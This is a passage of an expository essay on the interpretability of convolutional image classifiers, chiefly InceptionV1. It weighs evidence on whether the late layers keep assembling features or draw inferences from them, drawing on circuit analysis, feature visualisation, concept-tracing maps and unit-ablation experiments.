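# Late layers of convolutional networks: inference over features or continued feature assembly?

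## The layers of an image classifier and the question about the late ones

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "labrador retriever" or "sports car". The convolutional neural network has been a standard design for such programs since the early 2010s. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the numbers below it. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, and a training procedure adjusts millions of weights until the network labels most of its training photographs correctly.

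Researchers who study the internals of trained networks have a fairly detailed picture of the lower half of the stack. The first layers respond to edges and colour contrasts, the next ones to curves, textures and simple shapes, and units towards the middle respond to recognisable things such as dog heads and wheels. It is less clear what the remaining layers do with these features. They may keep combining them into larger and more abstract patterns, or they may do something closer to inference, using the presence of a wheel and a windscreen as evidence for a car.

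Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the name interpretability researchers now mostly use for the network that *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition with a twelfth of the parameters of the winner from two years before. ImageNet, its training set, holds over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) puts the network's top-5 accuracy at 89.5%, so the right class is among its five highest scores about nine times in ten. Later networks do much better, but researchers still usually study InceptionV1, partly because it is small enough to go through unit by unit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, adds that its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". That makes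 for clear examples, but findings from InceptionV1 may hold less cleanly in other networks.

### One photograph, from pixels to class scores

Take a photograph of a labrador. It enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Every later layer up to the final pooling step keeps its output in a similar format, a block with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. A channel is one detector applied at every position. On the way up the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows, as the layer sizes from Szegedy and colleagues show:

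| Stage | Output (rows × columns × channels) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 7×7 | 112×112×64 | 2,700 |
| Max pooling, then convolutions, 1×1 and 3×3 | 56×56×192 | 112,000 |
| Max pooling, then mixed3a and mixed3b | 28×28×256, then 480 channels | 539,000 |
| Max pooling, then mixed4a and mixed4b | 14×14×512 | 801,000 |
| mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed4e | 14×14×512, then 528 and 832 channels | 1,883,000 |
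| Max pooling, then mixed5a and mixed5b | 7×7×832, then 1,024 channels | 2,460,000 |
| Global average pooling | 1×1×1,024 | none |
| Readout | 1,000 class scores | 1,000,000 |

A convolution slides a small window of weights across the layer below. In the first layer the window measures 7 by 7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time, which is why the output has 112 rows and not 224. At each stop a unit multiplies every number under the window by the matching weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. This replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For unit *k* in layer *l*, at position (*x*, *y*), the activation is

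$$a^{l}_{k}(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{k,c}(i,j)\,a^{l-1}_{c}(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where *c* runs over the channels of the layer below, *i* and *j* run over the positions in the window, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. *Visualizing Weights*, another Distill article, accordingly describes one neuron's weights as a block with a width, a height and a slice for each input channel. A positive weight lets an input excite the unit, and a negative weight lets it inhibit. Suppose a unit has only two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −2, and a constant of zero. Inputs of 3 and 0 give an activation of 1.5. Inputs of 3 and 1 give −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so a modest amount of the second input has silenced the unit altogether.

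Max pooling sits between some of the layers and has no weights. It keeps the largest activation in each 3 by 3 window of a channel and moves two positions at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. This preserves strong responses but loses some of the information about their exact position.

The nine layers whose names begin with "mixed" are inception modules. A module runs four small computations, called branches, side by side on the same input and stacks the results. One branch is a 1×1 convolution, which combines channels at a single position. Two branches use a 1×1 convolution to reduce the number of channels, then apply a larger convolution, 3×3 in one branch and 5×5 in the other. The last branch pools and then applies a 1×1 convolution. In mixed4c, the four branches produce 128, 256, 64 and 64 channels, for a total of 512. Researchers usually treat a module as one layer, although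 the 3×3 and 5×5 branches each contain two rounds of weighted sum and ReLU.

After mixed5b the labrador has become 1,024 channels on a grid of 7 by 7. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions, *g<sub>c</sub>*. The readout, a last weighted sum, turns these means into a score for each class, the logit:

$$z_k=b_k+\sum_{c=1}^{1024}W_{k,c}\,g_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}}$$

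The right-hand formula is the softmax, which converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the logit for "labrador retriever" is 2 points higher than the logit for "golden retriever", labrador is about 7.4 times as probable (*e*² ≈ 7.4). The softmax never changes the order of the classes. There is also no ReLU between the averages and the logits, so the amount a channel adds to the labrador logit doesn't depend on the other 1,023 channels. Szegedy and colleagues included this linear layer mainly to make it easier for others to adapt the network to new sets of labels, and did not expect it to have a major effect.

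The late layers are those after high-level features first appear, up to and including the logits. A high-level feature represents an object or a recognisable part of one. In InceptionV1, the late layers begin at roughly mixed4c. They include eleven of the network's 22 layers with weights and, by the counts in the table, about 5.3 million of its 6.8 million weights.

The border is not sharp, and the way InceptionV1 was trained blurs it further. Szegedy and colleagues attached extra classifiers to intermediate layers, expecting this to encourage the lower stages to tell classes apart. The middle layers were therefore trained partly to classify directly, as well as to supply useful features to the layers above.

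### Features, circuits and the trouble with single neurons

A feature is a property of the image that a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. "Neuron" here usually means a whole channel, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give the example of curve detectors, which are units in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether such meaningful features are typical, since some hold that networks respond mostly to texture and local structure. The dispute about late layers assumes that networks do contain meaningful features, since there has to be something like a wheel detector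 before anyone can ask what the network does with it.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the curve-detector circuit, simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed the full ones through a 5×5 grid of weights. Where the two have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the arc of the curve, so each short stretch of arc adds to the total. Where the orientations are opposed, the weights are negative. Olah and colleagues get this picture by multiplying two successive convolutions together, which they acknowledge ignores one ReLU. They also point out that a claim about a circuit can be refuted, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

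Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual example is unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations.

Olah and colleagues attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. For instance, mixed4c has a car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that respond mainly to dogs. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions can hold exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, though only *n* that are exactly perpendicular. Later layers can still separate the two features as long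 as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph.

More recent work supports this, at least for the early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the layers up to mixed3b. These autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and they revealed curve detectors that inspecting single neurons had not. A list of what each neuron responds to can therefore leave out some of a layer's features, which matters for studying how late layers use their inputs.

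Instead of studying single neurons, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of one layer's activations, while keeping the network itself fixed. If a probe on mixed4a can separate dogs from cats, a weighted sum is enough to extract that distinction from the layer, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. InceptionV1's own readout has the same form as a probe on the averaged channels of mixed5b, except that it was trained together with all the layers below it.

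### How researchers find out what a unit responds to

The usual tool for putting a name to a unit is feature visualisation, which optimises an image so that it strongly activates a chosen neuron, channel or direction. In symbols, the aim is an image

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\,\big(a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big)$$

where *a<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of unit *k* on image *x*, *R* is a regulariser, that is, a penalty on images of an unnatural kind, and *λ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the procedure in detail. It begins with random noise. Since every step of the network is differentiable, a computer can work out for each pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the objective. It nudges all the pixels in the favourable direction and repeats, 2,560 times for most of the pictures in their article.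 This is gradient ascent, the mirror image of the procedure that trains the network: the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Without further constraints, the image fills with high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the noise but also discourages edges. Another is transformation robustness, which favours images that still excite the unit after small random distortions. At each step, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by at most 5%, rotate it by at most 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 and crop the padding. This removes noise that depends on exact pixel positions. This version has no term like *R*, because the requirement to score well across random distortions regularises the image. Olah and colleagues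 also optimise the image's spatial frequencies, with the colours decorrelated, instead of its raw pixels, which gives better pictures sooner.

The same method works on a logit and produces a picture of what raises the score for a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer the logit to the probability as a target, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely. They add that one can see the logits as the evidence for each class.

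An optimised image shows something that is enough to activate a unit, but not everything that activates it, so researchers compare it with dataset examples, the real photographs that activate the unit most. These photographs can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the optimisation missed. But they also contain much that merely accompanies the cause of the activation, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the activation. For example, the simplest visualisation of unit 143 in mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, and a viewer might take the unit for a detector of the tops of dog heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of dog fur. Researchers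 disagree about how far such visualisations can be trusted in the late layers.

### Two views of the late layers

On the assembly view, late layers build more abstract features by the same kind of computation as early layers. Detecting a car from its wheels is roughly like detecting a curve from short arcs. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the Distill article, describes the lower part of this series, in which edges are used to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. The assembly view extends the series to whole objects and then to classes. Hohman and colleagues call it reasonable to hypothesise that features at every stage come from combining many features of previous layers. If the view is right, late circuits should look like early ones. Their weights should have a spatial layout, with one part expected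 above or beside another, and their responses should rise gradually as more of the parts appear. The style of computation should not change at any particular depth. The labrador logit would be another feature, more abstract than the rest, and an image optimised for it should show a labrador or pieces of one.

On the inference view, late layers draw conclusions from features already detected, in a way that resembles logical reasoning. Once a layer contains a dog-head detector, its activation can play the part of a statement, "there is a dog head here", and what one does with statements is to join them, offer them as alternatives, deny them or let one rule out another. If this is right, the weights of a late unit should make sense as a rule about features, with less regard to how those features lie in the image. The unit's response to two features together should often differ from the sum of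 its responses to each alone. Signs of one conclusion should suppress its rivals. All of this should be commoner after high-level features appear than before. A late unit might even lack a characteristic look, since photographs that support the same conclusion need not have anything visible in common. ("Inference" has a second meaning in machine learning, where it refers to running a trained network on new data. In that sense every layer takes part in inference, and neither view denies it.)

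The architecture of InceptionV1 is compatible with both inference over features and continued feature assembly. Units in mixed5b, like those in the first convolution, compute a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, and the readout computes only a weighted sum. Szegedy and colleagues set aside no component for logic or for assembling shapes, so the dispute is about what the network computes with its learned weights. Interpretability researchers are not split into two groups over it. Olah and colleagues write in *Zoom In* that one can watch a dog head "be assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue", and two sentences later that some circuits implement AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both) over high-level features.

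## The case that late layers go on assembling features

The idea that a network assembles objects from parts predates circuit analysis, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) contains some of its best-known illustrations. The network in the paper closely followed the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, and a softmax layer.

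Zeiler and Fergus picked one activation in a layer, set all the others in that layer to zero, and passed the result down through a "deconvolutional network", which approximately reverses the layers one at a time. To reverse a layer, unpooling first puts each value back where the maximum had been, a position recorded during the forward pass. A ReLU then removes negative values, and the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread the remaining values over the layer beneath. The final output is an image in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. This method always starts from a real photograph, unlike feature visualisation, which starts from noise.

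Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest activations for each of a random sample of channels. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Layer 4 responded to more class-specific features, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Optimised images for InceptionV1 show much the same progression. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes textures in mixed3a and mixed3b, parts of objects first appearing in mixed4a, and palm trees, wheels and houses in mixed4c.

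These pictures establish the order in which kinds of feature appear. They are weaker evidence about how layer 5 detects a keyboard from layer 4's features, since a network that used those features as premises could produce the same series. Each reconstruction also depends heavily on its photograph, which supplies the recorded positions. Zeiler and Fergus did check that they had located the right region by covering it with a grey square, and the channel's activity fell sharply. Some late features were not objects. The top nine photographs for one layer-5 channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

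### The same template at two depths

The weights are better evidence of how a layer works. In the curve circuit, early curve detectors excite the full curve detector along an arc, and detectors for opposed curves inhibit it. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a search for tangents, since each early detector matches a short piece that touches the larger curve. Off the arc, the weights are small and negative or close to zero. If an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the full detector's, its weights are larger on the side of the arc where it fits better. The pattern rotates with the full detector's orientation, so the circuit for one curve detector is roughly a rotated copy of the next.

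A unit built like this should respond by degrees, and unit 379 of mixed3b does. It responds most to clean arcs in its preferred orientation and weakly to arcs that are too flat or slightly turned. Its most negative totals, before the ReLU, come from curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) builds curve detectors by hand from the same principles, and they respond approximately as those in InceptionV1 do across a range of radii and orientations. This is very strong evidence for the circuit, because it shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce most of the behaviour.

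The curve detector in mixed3b and the car detector in mixed4c use the same operation, an ordinary convolution and ReLU. In both, the weights for each input feature work as a template. They are positive where the feature ought to appear, and they can be negative where it would count against the unit's pattern. The curve detector's input features are short curves in various orientations. The car detector's are much higher-level and include windows and wheels, and its weights favour windows at the top of the patch it covers and wheels at the bottom. The scale also differs, since one step across the grid covers 8 pixels of the photograph in mixed3b and 16 in mixed4c.

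An experimenter could test this by turning a photograph of a car upside down. Even if the wheel and window detectors still respond, the car detector's total should fall, because every part is now in the wrong place. If the unit followed a rule such as "a wheel and a window are present", turning the photograph would make no difference. Position also matters in the dog-head circuit, where the units for a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side.

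The evidence for the car detector is weaker than the evidence for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues offer no hand-built version of the car detector. They report finding curve detectors in several other networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, although they describe this evidence as anecdotal. They report nothing comparable for the car circuit, so it is unclear whether that circuit is typical.

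The next layer spreads this car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which is the earlier example of superposition. Olah and colleagues take this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell cars and dogs apart. The spreading looks like a way to store the car feature. It hardly counts as inference, since a car is no evidence of a dog, and it adds no new part to the car either.

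Superposition makes the assembly view harder to test. Once the car feature is spread across many dog neurons, a later unit that depends on cars has a template spread across those neurons too, mixed with whatever the unit takes from the dog feature. The circuits researchers can read may therefore be those unaffected by superposition, and there could be fewer of these in later layers.

### Logic in the early layers

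Someone who holds the assembly view can accept that some late circuits behave like logic, because some very early ones do as well. Most units in InceptionV1's first layer are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one orientation with the dark side on one particular side. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. Let *e* be the weighted sum that the first filter of a pair computes, so that *e* is positive if the left side is dark and negative if the right side is. The second filter then computes −*e*. A unit in the second convolutional layer that gives each of them a weight of 1 receives

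$$\max(0,e)+\max(0,-e)=|e|$$

The total is 3 whether *e* is 3 or −3. Without the ReLU, the two terms would cancel and the unit would receive no input from any edge. Such units, called complex Gabors, respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They also take input from several filters of similar orientation, which makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

In the second layer, a circuit detects a dark left side and a dark right side separately, then responds to either. This is a union over cases. Olah and colleagues find the same pattern many layers later, where a single unit combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The second layer is also a 1×1 convolution, so its weights have no spatial layout. Units that ignore where their inputs lie are therefore not unique to the late layers.

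Early layers also compute something like negation. Mixed3a contains black-and-white detectors that respond to the absence of colour. Their large weights are almost all negative and come from colour detectors, so they compute roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). Mixed3b has units that detect object boundaries by combining several cues, including a change of colour and a change from fine to coarse texture, mostly regardless of the direction of the change. Combining cues to decide that one object ends and another begins sounds a lot like inference, and it happens before most high-level features exist.

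These examples rule out one argument for the inference view, that late layers must do a new kind of work because a late unit computes OR. They don't establish the assembly view, because they are equally consistent with inference starting in the second layer. A few selected units also can't show how common such patterns are at each depth, so they don't test the inference view's prediction that the patterns become more common after high-level features appear.

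### Abstraction by filtering and pooling

Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), gives a philosophical account of why repeating the same operations should lead to abstraction. He starts from John Locke's puzzle about how anyone could get the general idea of a triangle from seeing particular ones. The idea has to cover triangles that are equilateral, scalene, large, small and tilted, yet no single triangle can have all of these properties. Buckner's answer, which he calls transformational abstraction, is that a system can transform its representations step by step until all triangles, even those that first looked quite different, lie closer to one another than to squares.

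Buckner argues that convolutional networks build complex features from simpler ones by alternating two operations. Filters, each a convolution followed by a ReLU, detect a feature in one particular form, such as a line at a certain angle and place. Pooling units then make the response depend less on exactly where the line is. The next filters receive these less position-sensitive responses, so they can build angles from lines and figures from angles without a separate detector for every possible arrangement. Buckner traces the scheme to Hubel and Wiesel, who in 1962 reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one position and others that tolerate small shifts. In 1979, Fukushima used the same two kinds of unit in an early deep network, the Neocognitron.

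On this account, one representation is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that makes those tasks difficult. Buckner calls this nuisance variation, and in photographs it includes size, position and rotation. Abstraction is therefore a matter of degree. A chair detector is more abstract than an edge detector because it tolerates more nuisance variation, and the same pair of operations can take a network from one to the other. No layer has to contain a definition of a chair. Buckner adds that convolutional networks had reached 50 to 70% accuracy on chairs, the hardest of 20 classes in a standard set of difficult photographs.

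InceptionV1 fits this account only loosely. It halves its grid by max pooling at four points, but the five modules from mixed4a to mixed4e have no such step between them, although each contains a small pooling branch. Complex Gabors become tolerant of which side is dark through a weighted sum, which Buckner's scheme would assign to the filters. He allows that max pooling may be only one of several ways to produce such tolerance. He also cites evidence that information about position and pose is most accessible in the deepest layers, so a network can't simply discard it from layer to layer.

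A more serious limit is that Buckner sets the final classifier aside. In a footnote, he describes it as a component that draws boundaries between categories and that many other machine-learning methods also use. His account therefore supports the assembly view for the convolutional layers, perhaps up to mixed5b, but doesn't cover the step that produces the class scores.

Buckner also doubts that a convolutional network could, without help, detect the most abstract properties, such as the size of a set or the logical validity of an argument. These properties stay the same however the elements are reordered, and it is unclear how convolution and pooling could check every reordering. If a network's late layers turned out to evaluate validity, filtering and pooling as he describes them probably would not explain it.

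### Tracing concepts from layer to layer

Circuits that researchers pick by hand may not be representative. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead uses an automatic procedure to find concepts in each layer of a trained network and estimate how much each one contributes to concepts in later layers. A concept here is the centre of a cluster in a layer's activations. It can involve many neurons at once, so superposition is less of an obstacle.

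The procedure works on one class at a time, starting with photographs of that class. It divides each photograph into regions with similar activations at the highest chosen layer, then divides each region further using the activations of the next layer down, and so on to the lowest layer. Next, it blanks out everything outside each region, runs the region through the network, and groups the resulting activations across photographs. Each group is a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt".

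To connect an earlier concept *A* to a later concept *B*, the procedure trains a linear classifier to separate regions showing *A* from random images. This gives a direction for *A* in the earlier layer. For every region that shows *B*, the program then works out whether a small step in *A*'s direction would bring the later layer's activation closer to the centre of *B*. The strength of the connection is the fraction of regions for which it would:

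$$s_{A\to B}=\frac{\text{number of } B \text{ regions that a step towards } A \text{ brings closer to } B}{\text{number of } B \text{ regions}}$$

A strength of 0.9 means that the step helps in nine regions out of ten. It doesn't say how much it helps.

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by subtracting their directions from the activations. Across 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, this reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions did. Concepts with stronger paths to a class also tended to come from regions that gave the class a higher logit, so the connections are somewhat related to the network's output.

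One of their maps covers three layers of InceptionV1 for the class "jay". In mixed5b, one concept represents blue jays and another represents other jays. Both draw on bird parts, a branch and background in mixed4c, which in turn draw on colours and bird parts in an early convolutional layer. In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, a concept in the ninth for a wheel on the road draws on wheels and asphalt in the eighth. The assembly view predicts these kinds of combination.

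Similar evidence comes from another network, ResNet50, which labelled a photograph of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The network's activations for the wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four layers that Kowal and colleagues examined, its activations for the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts. The mistake seems to have built up over several layers rather than in a single step at the end. This is one photograph, and Kowal and colleagues say only that the mismatched concepts may have caused the error.

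Kowal and colleagues mapped every layer of two convolutional networks, VGG16 and the smaller MobileNetv3, and one transformer, MViT, for ten classes each. In all three, the average number of concepts per class peaks 30 to 40% of the way through the network, at around 20, and falls to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. The average branching factor, which measures how widely concepts connect to those in the neighbouring layer, ranges from 5 to 15 before also falling to about two.

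The number of concepts seems to fall reliably in later layers, but connections do not consistently get stronger. When Kowal and colleagues sampled only four layers per network, over 50 classes, they found many weak concepts early on and fewer, stronger ones later. With every layer included, average connection strength decreases in the later layers of VGG16 and drops steeply just before the end of MobileNetv3.

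These maps are good evidence that late concepts depend on many earlier ones, but much weaker evidence about how late concepts combine them. The procedure finds the regions for a lower layer by dividing up the regions of the layer above, so some of the nesting of parts within wholes is built in. It also measures the effect of each earlier concept separately. It could therefore return the same two strengths whether wheels and asphalt each contribute a fixed amount to "wheel on the road" or each counts for much more when the other is present. Only the second case would suggest an AND.

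### Classes that are not larger visual parts

The jay's background raises an objection. Kowal and colleagues find that both the bird and the scene contribute strongly to the class score, yet a branch is not part of a jay. The problem is clearer with scene classes such as "ski resort". One photograph might show a chairlift over a slope, another a row of chalets in the snow, and a third a queue of people holding skis. A ski resort has no standard arrangement of parts, as a car does with its windows above its wheels, so nobody could draw the larger shape that these photographs are supposed to share. It seems more natural to say that a network infers from the snow and the lifts that this is a ski resort.

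On this view, a template can be a pattern of features as well as a picture. An edge filter compares a patch of pixels with a stored pattern by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. InceptionV1's readout does the same with 1,024 channel averages in place of pixels. Suppose the readout gives snow a weight of 2, chairlifts 3, chalets 1 and sand −2. A field with a snow average of 2 and nothing else scores 4. A photograph with snow at 2 and chalets at 1 scores 5, and one with snow, chairlifts and chalets all at 1 scores 6. No single feature is necessary, and the score rises gradually as more of the pattern appears. A curve detector responds to an incomplete arc in much the same way.

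Zeiler and Fergus provide some evidence that class scores depend on several features at once. They moved a grey square across three photographs and recorded how the output changed. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct class most. In a photograph of a pomeranian, covering the dog's face but not the ball changed the top label to "tennis ball". Both results are what one would expect if the network added up weighted features for each class and chose the class with the highest total. However, three photographs are only illustrations, and a rule such as "if there is no dog face, go by the ball" would also explain the pomeranian result.

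This reply does not extend to spatial layout, because InceptionV1 averages over the 49 positions before the readout. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied has no such average, so its first fully connected layer receives all 9,216 values from the top convolutional layer with their positions intact. Even there, information about particular parts seems to fade. Zeiler and Fergus masked the same part of the face in five frontal photographs of dogs and measured how consistently the features changed, with lower scores for greater consistency. In layer 5, masking an eye scored 0.067 or 0.069 and masking the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random regions. By layer 7, the second fully connected layer, the parts scored 0.068 to 0.069 and random regions 0.073, a difference well within the reported spread. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing breeds. Five photographs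 are weak evidence, but the result gives little support to the idea that the last layers go on assembling parts by position.

Once spatial layout is gone, "template" covers any weighted sum, so the readout is a template by definition. No experiment on the readout could then count against the assembly view, which leaves the view with little content there. The view can be tested in the layers from mixed4c to mixed5b, where the 3×3 and 5×5 weights can still encode a spatial arrangement. If most units in those layers ignored the positions of their inputs, or responded to pairs of features in ways that neither feature alone would predict, that would be strong evidence against the view.

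## The case that late layers draw inferences from features

Some late circuits in InceptionV1 look less like templates than the car detector does. Olah and colleagues describe some of them as AND, OR or XOR circuits over high-level features. They also give examples of assembly, and they don't claim that logic replaces it at any particular depth. Their most detailed example of logic is a circuit for dog heads.

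### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

ImageNet has around a hundred dog classes, so InceptionV1 unsurprisingly has many units for dogs. One group of these units, spread over four layers, deals with which way a head faces.

For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways. Each unit that detects something facing left has a counterpart for the same thing facing right. At every step, the two pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, which sharpens the contrast between them. The pathways then converge on units that respond to a dog head facing either way, which completes the union over cases. Olah and colleagues add that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit "some XOR like properties".

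A simplified version shows where the XOR comes from. Let *l* and *r* be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place in the image, and let *c* be the strength of the inhibition. The two pathways and their union are then

$$L=\max(0,\;l-c\,r),\qquad R=\max(0,\;r-c\,l),\qquad U=L+R$$

A clear left-facing head, with *l* = 3 and *r* = 0, gives a union of 3 for any *c*. If *l* and *r* are both 3, the union is 6 without inhibition, 3 with *c* = 0.5 and 0 with *c* = 1. So the same wiring can add up evidence or act like an OR or an XOR, depending on the size of the negative weights. The real circuit has several such stages, and its weights also depend on position.

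On the inference view, the negative weights in this circuit encode the fact that a single head can't face both ways, so evidence for one direction is evidence against the other. The union then resembles a proof by cases, since "dog head" follows whether the head faces left or right. Olah and colleagues point out a much simpler alternative, in which a unit tolerates both directions by responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout without much regard to their positions. They were somewhat surprised that training produced separate cases instead.

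However, earlier layers already have all of these ingredients. With *c* = 1, the union equals |*l* − *r*|, which complex Gabors compute in the second layer. Curve detectors in mixed3b also inhibit one another's patterns. Only the content of the inputs is new, as they now represent parts of animals.

The union step also has a spatial layout, which a simple OR would not need. A left-facing head excites the final unit across a region that extends from the centre in one direction, and the region for a right-facing head extends in another, so the snouts can fall at the same point. A proponent of the assembly view can fairly describe this as two templates aligned at the snout.

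It is also unclear how much the rest of the network depends on the two pathways. Olah and colleagues mention more direct routes by which eyes, fur and other parts influence the later head detectors. If those routes are strong enough, the mirrored pathways could have little effect on the labels.

In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that one way researchers can check that they aren't fooling themselves is to change a circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. Removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The direct routes evidently don't make up for the loss. The result appears as a single line on a slide, without an error rate, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was or how many left-facing animals the network also misclassified.

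Both views predict this result, because the response to a right-facing animal should weaken equally whether the missing unit supplied a premise or a part. Removing only the negative weights between the pathways would be a more informative test. If the XOR reading is right, the final unit should then respond more strongly than before to an image with evidence for both directions in the same place, and about as strongly as before to an ordinary head.

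It is also unclear how typical the circuit is. In the same talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. Coverage of the late layers must have been far lower, and the best-understood circuits there may be unusually tidy.

### Objects as evidence for scenes

Scene classes such as "ski resort" are a promising place to look for inference. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene classes. This network ends in three fully connected layers, which give it more opportunity to combine features late in the network than InceptionV1's single readout layer does.

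Bau and colleagues first gave each unit a label. They marked the positions where a unit's activation was in its top 1%, and used a separate segmentation program to mark where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared in the same photographs. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where both marks fall divided by the area where at least one does. In the last convolutional layer, the 512 units matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched 28 objects and 25 parts. One unit in the last layer detected aeroplanes, although the training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not aeroplanes.

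To test what the network does with these detectors, Bau and colleagues then forced chosen units to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others. For "ski resort", the four units whose individual removal reduced accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
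|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes behave similarly. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowers its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowers it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the units on training photographs and measured the damage on separate ones, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter in the test set. Removing the 20 ski-resort units hardly changes accuracy over all classes, so the damage isn't general either.

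These figures also help with an older dispute over whether single units matter. One set of ablation experiments had suggested that units highly selective for a class might harm a network's performance. In reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) showed that a unit's selectivity predicts its importance to specific classes reasonably well. An average over hundreds of classes can easily hide such an effect.

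The experiment is good evidence that the network uses objects to classify scenes. Bau and colleagues describe the object detectors as splitting each scene class into simpler sub-problems. They also examined images that an attacker had altered imperceptibly to change the network's label. In one, a ski resort now labelled "bedroom", the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded more weakly, and those for beds, sofas and heads responded where there were none. The label still matched the detectors' responses when those responses were wrong about the photograph, much as a valid argument can lead from false premises to a false conclusion.

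But there is little evidence that the network follows strict logical rules. If it required snow AND mountains AND houses AND trees, removing all four detectors should have reduced accuracy to chance, but it stayed at 64.0%. Several units often match the same concept, so other units may still have detected the snow. A simpler possibility is that each object adds some support and no single one is required. Bau and colleagues also found that most of a class's important units are positively correlated with it, so these units mainly add evidence for a scene and seldom rule one out.

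### Logical formulas for single units

Network dissection gives each unit one label, which is not enough for a unit that follows a more complicated rule. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead searched for a logical formula that describes where each unit is active. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, again trained on Places365. The formulas used AND, OR and NOT to combine concepts from a set of 1,105, which people had marked pixel by pixel in scene photographs.

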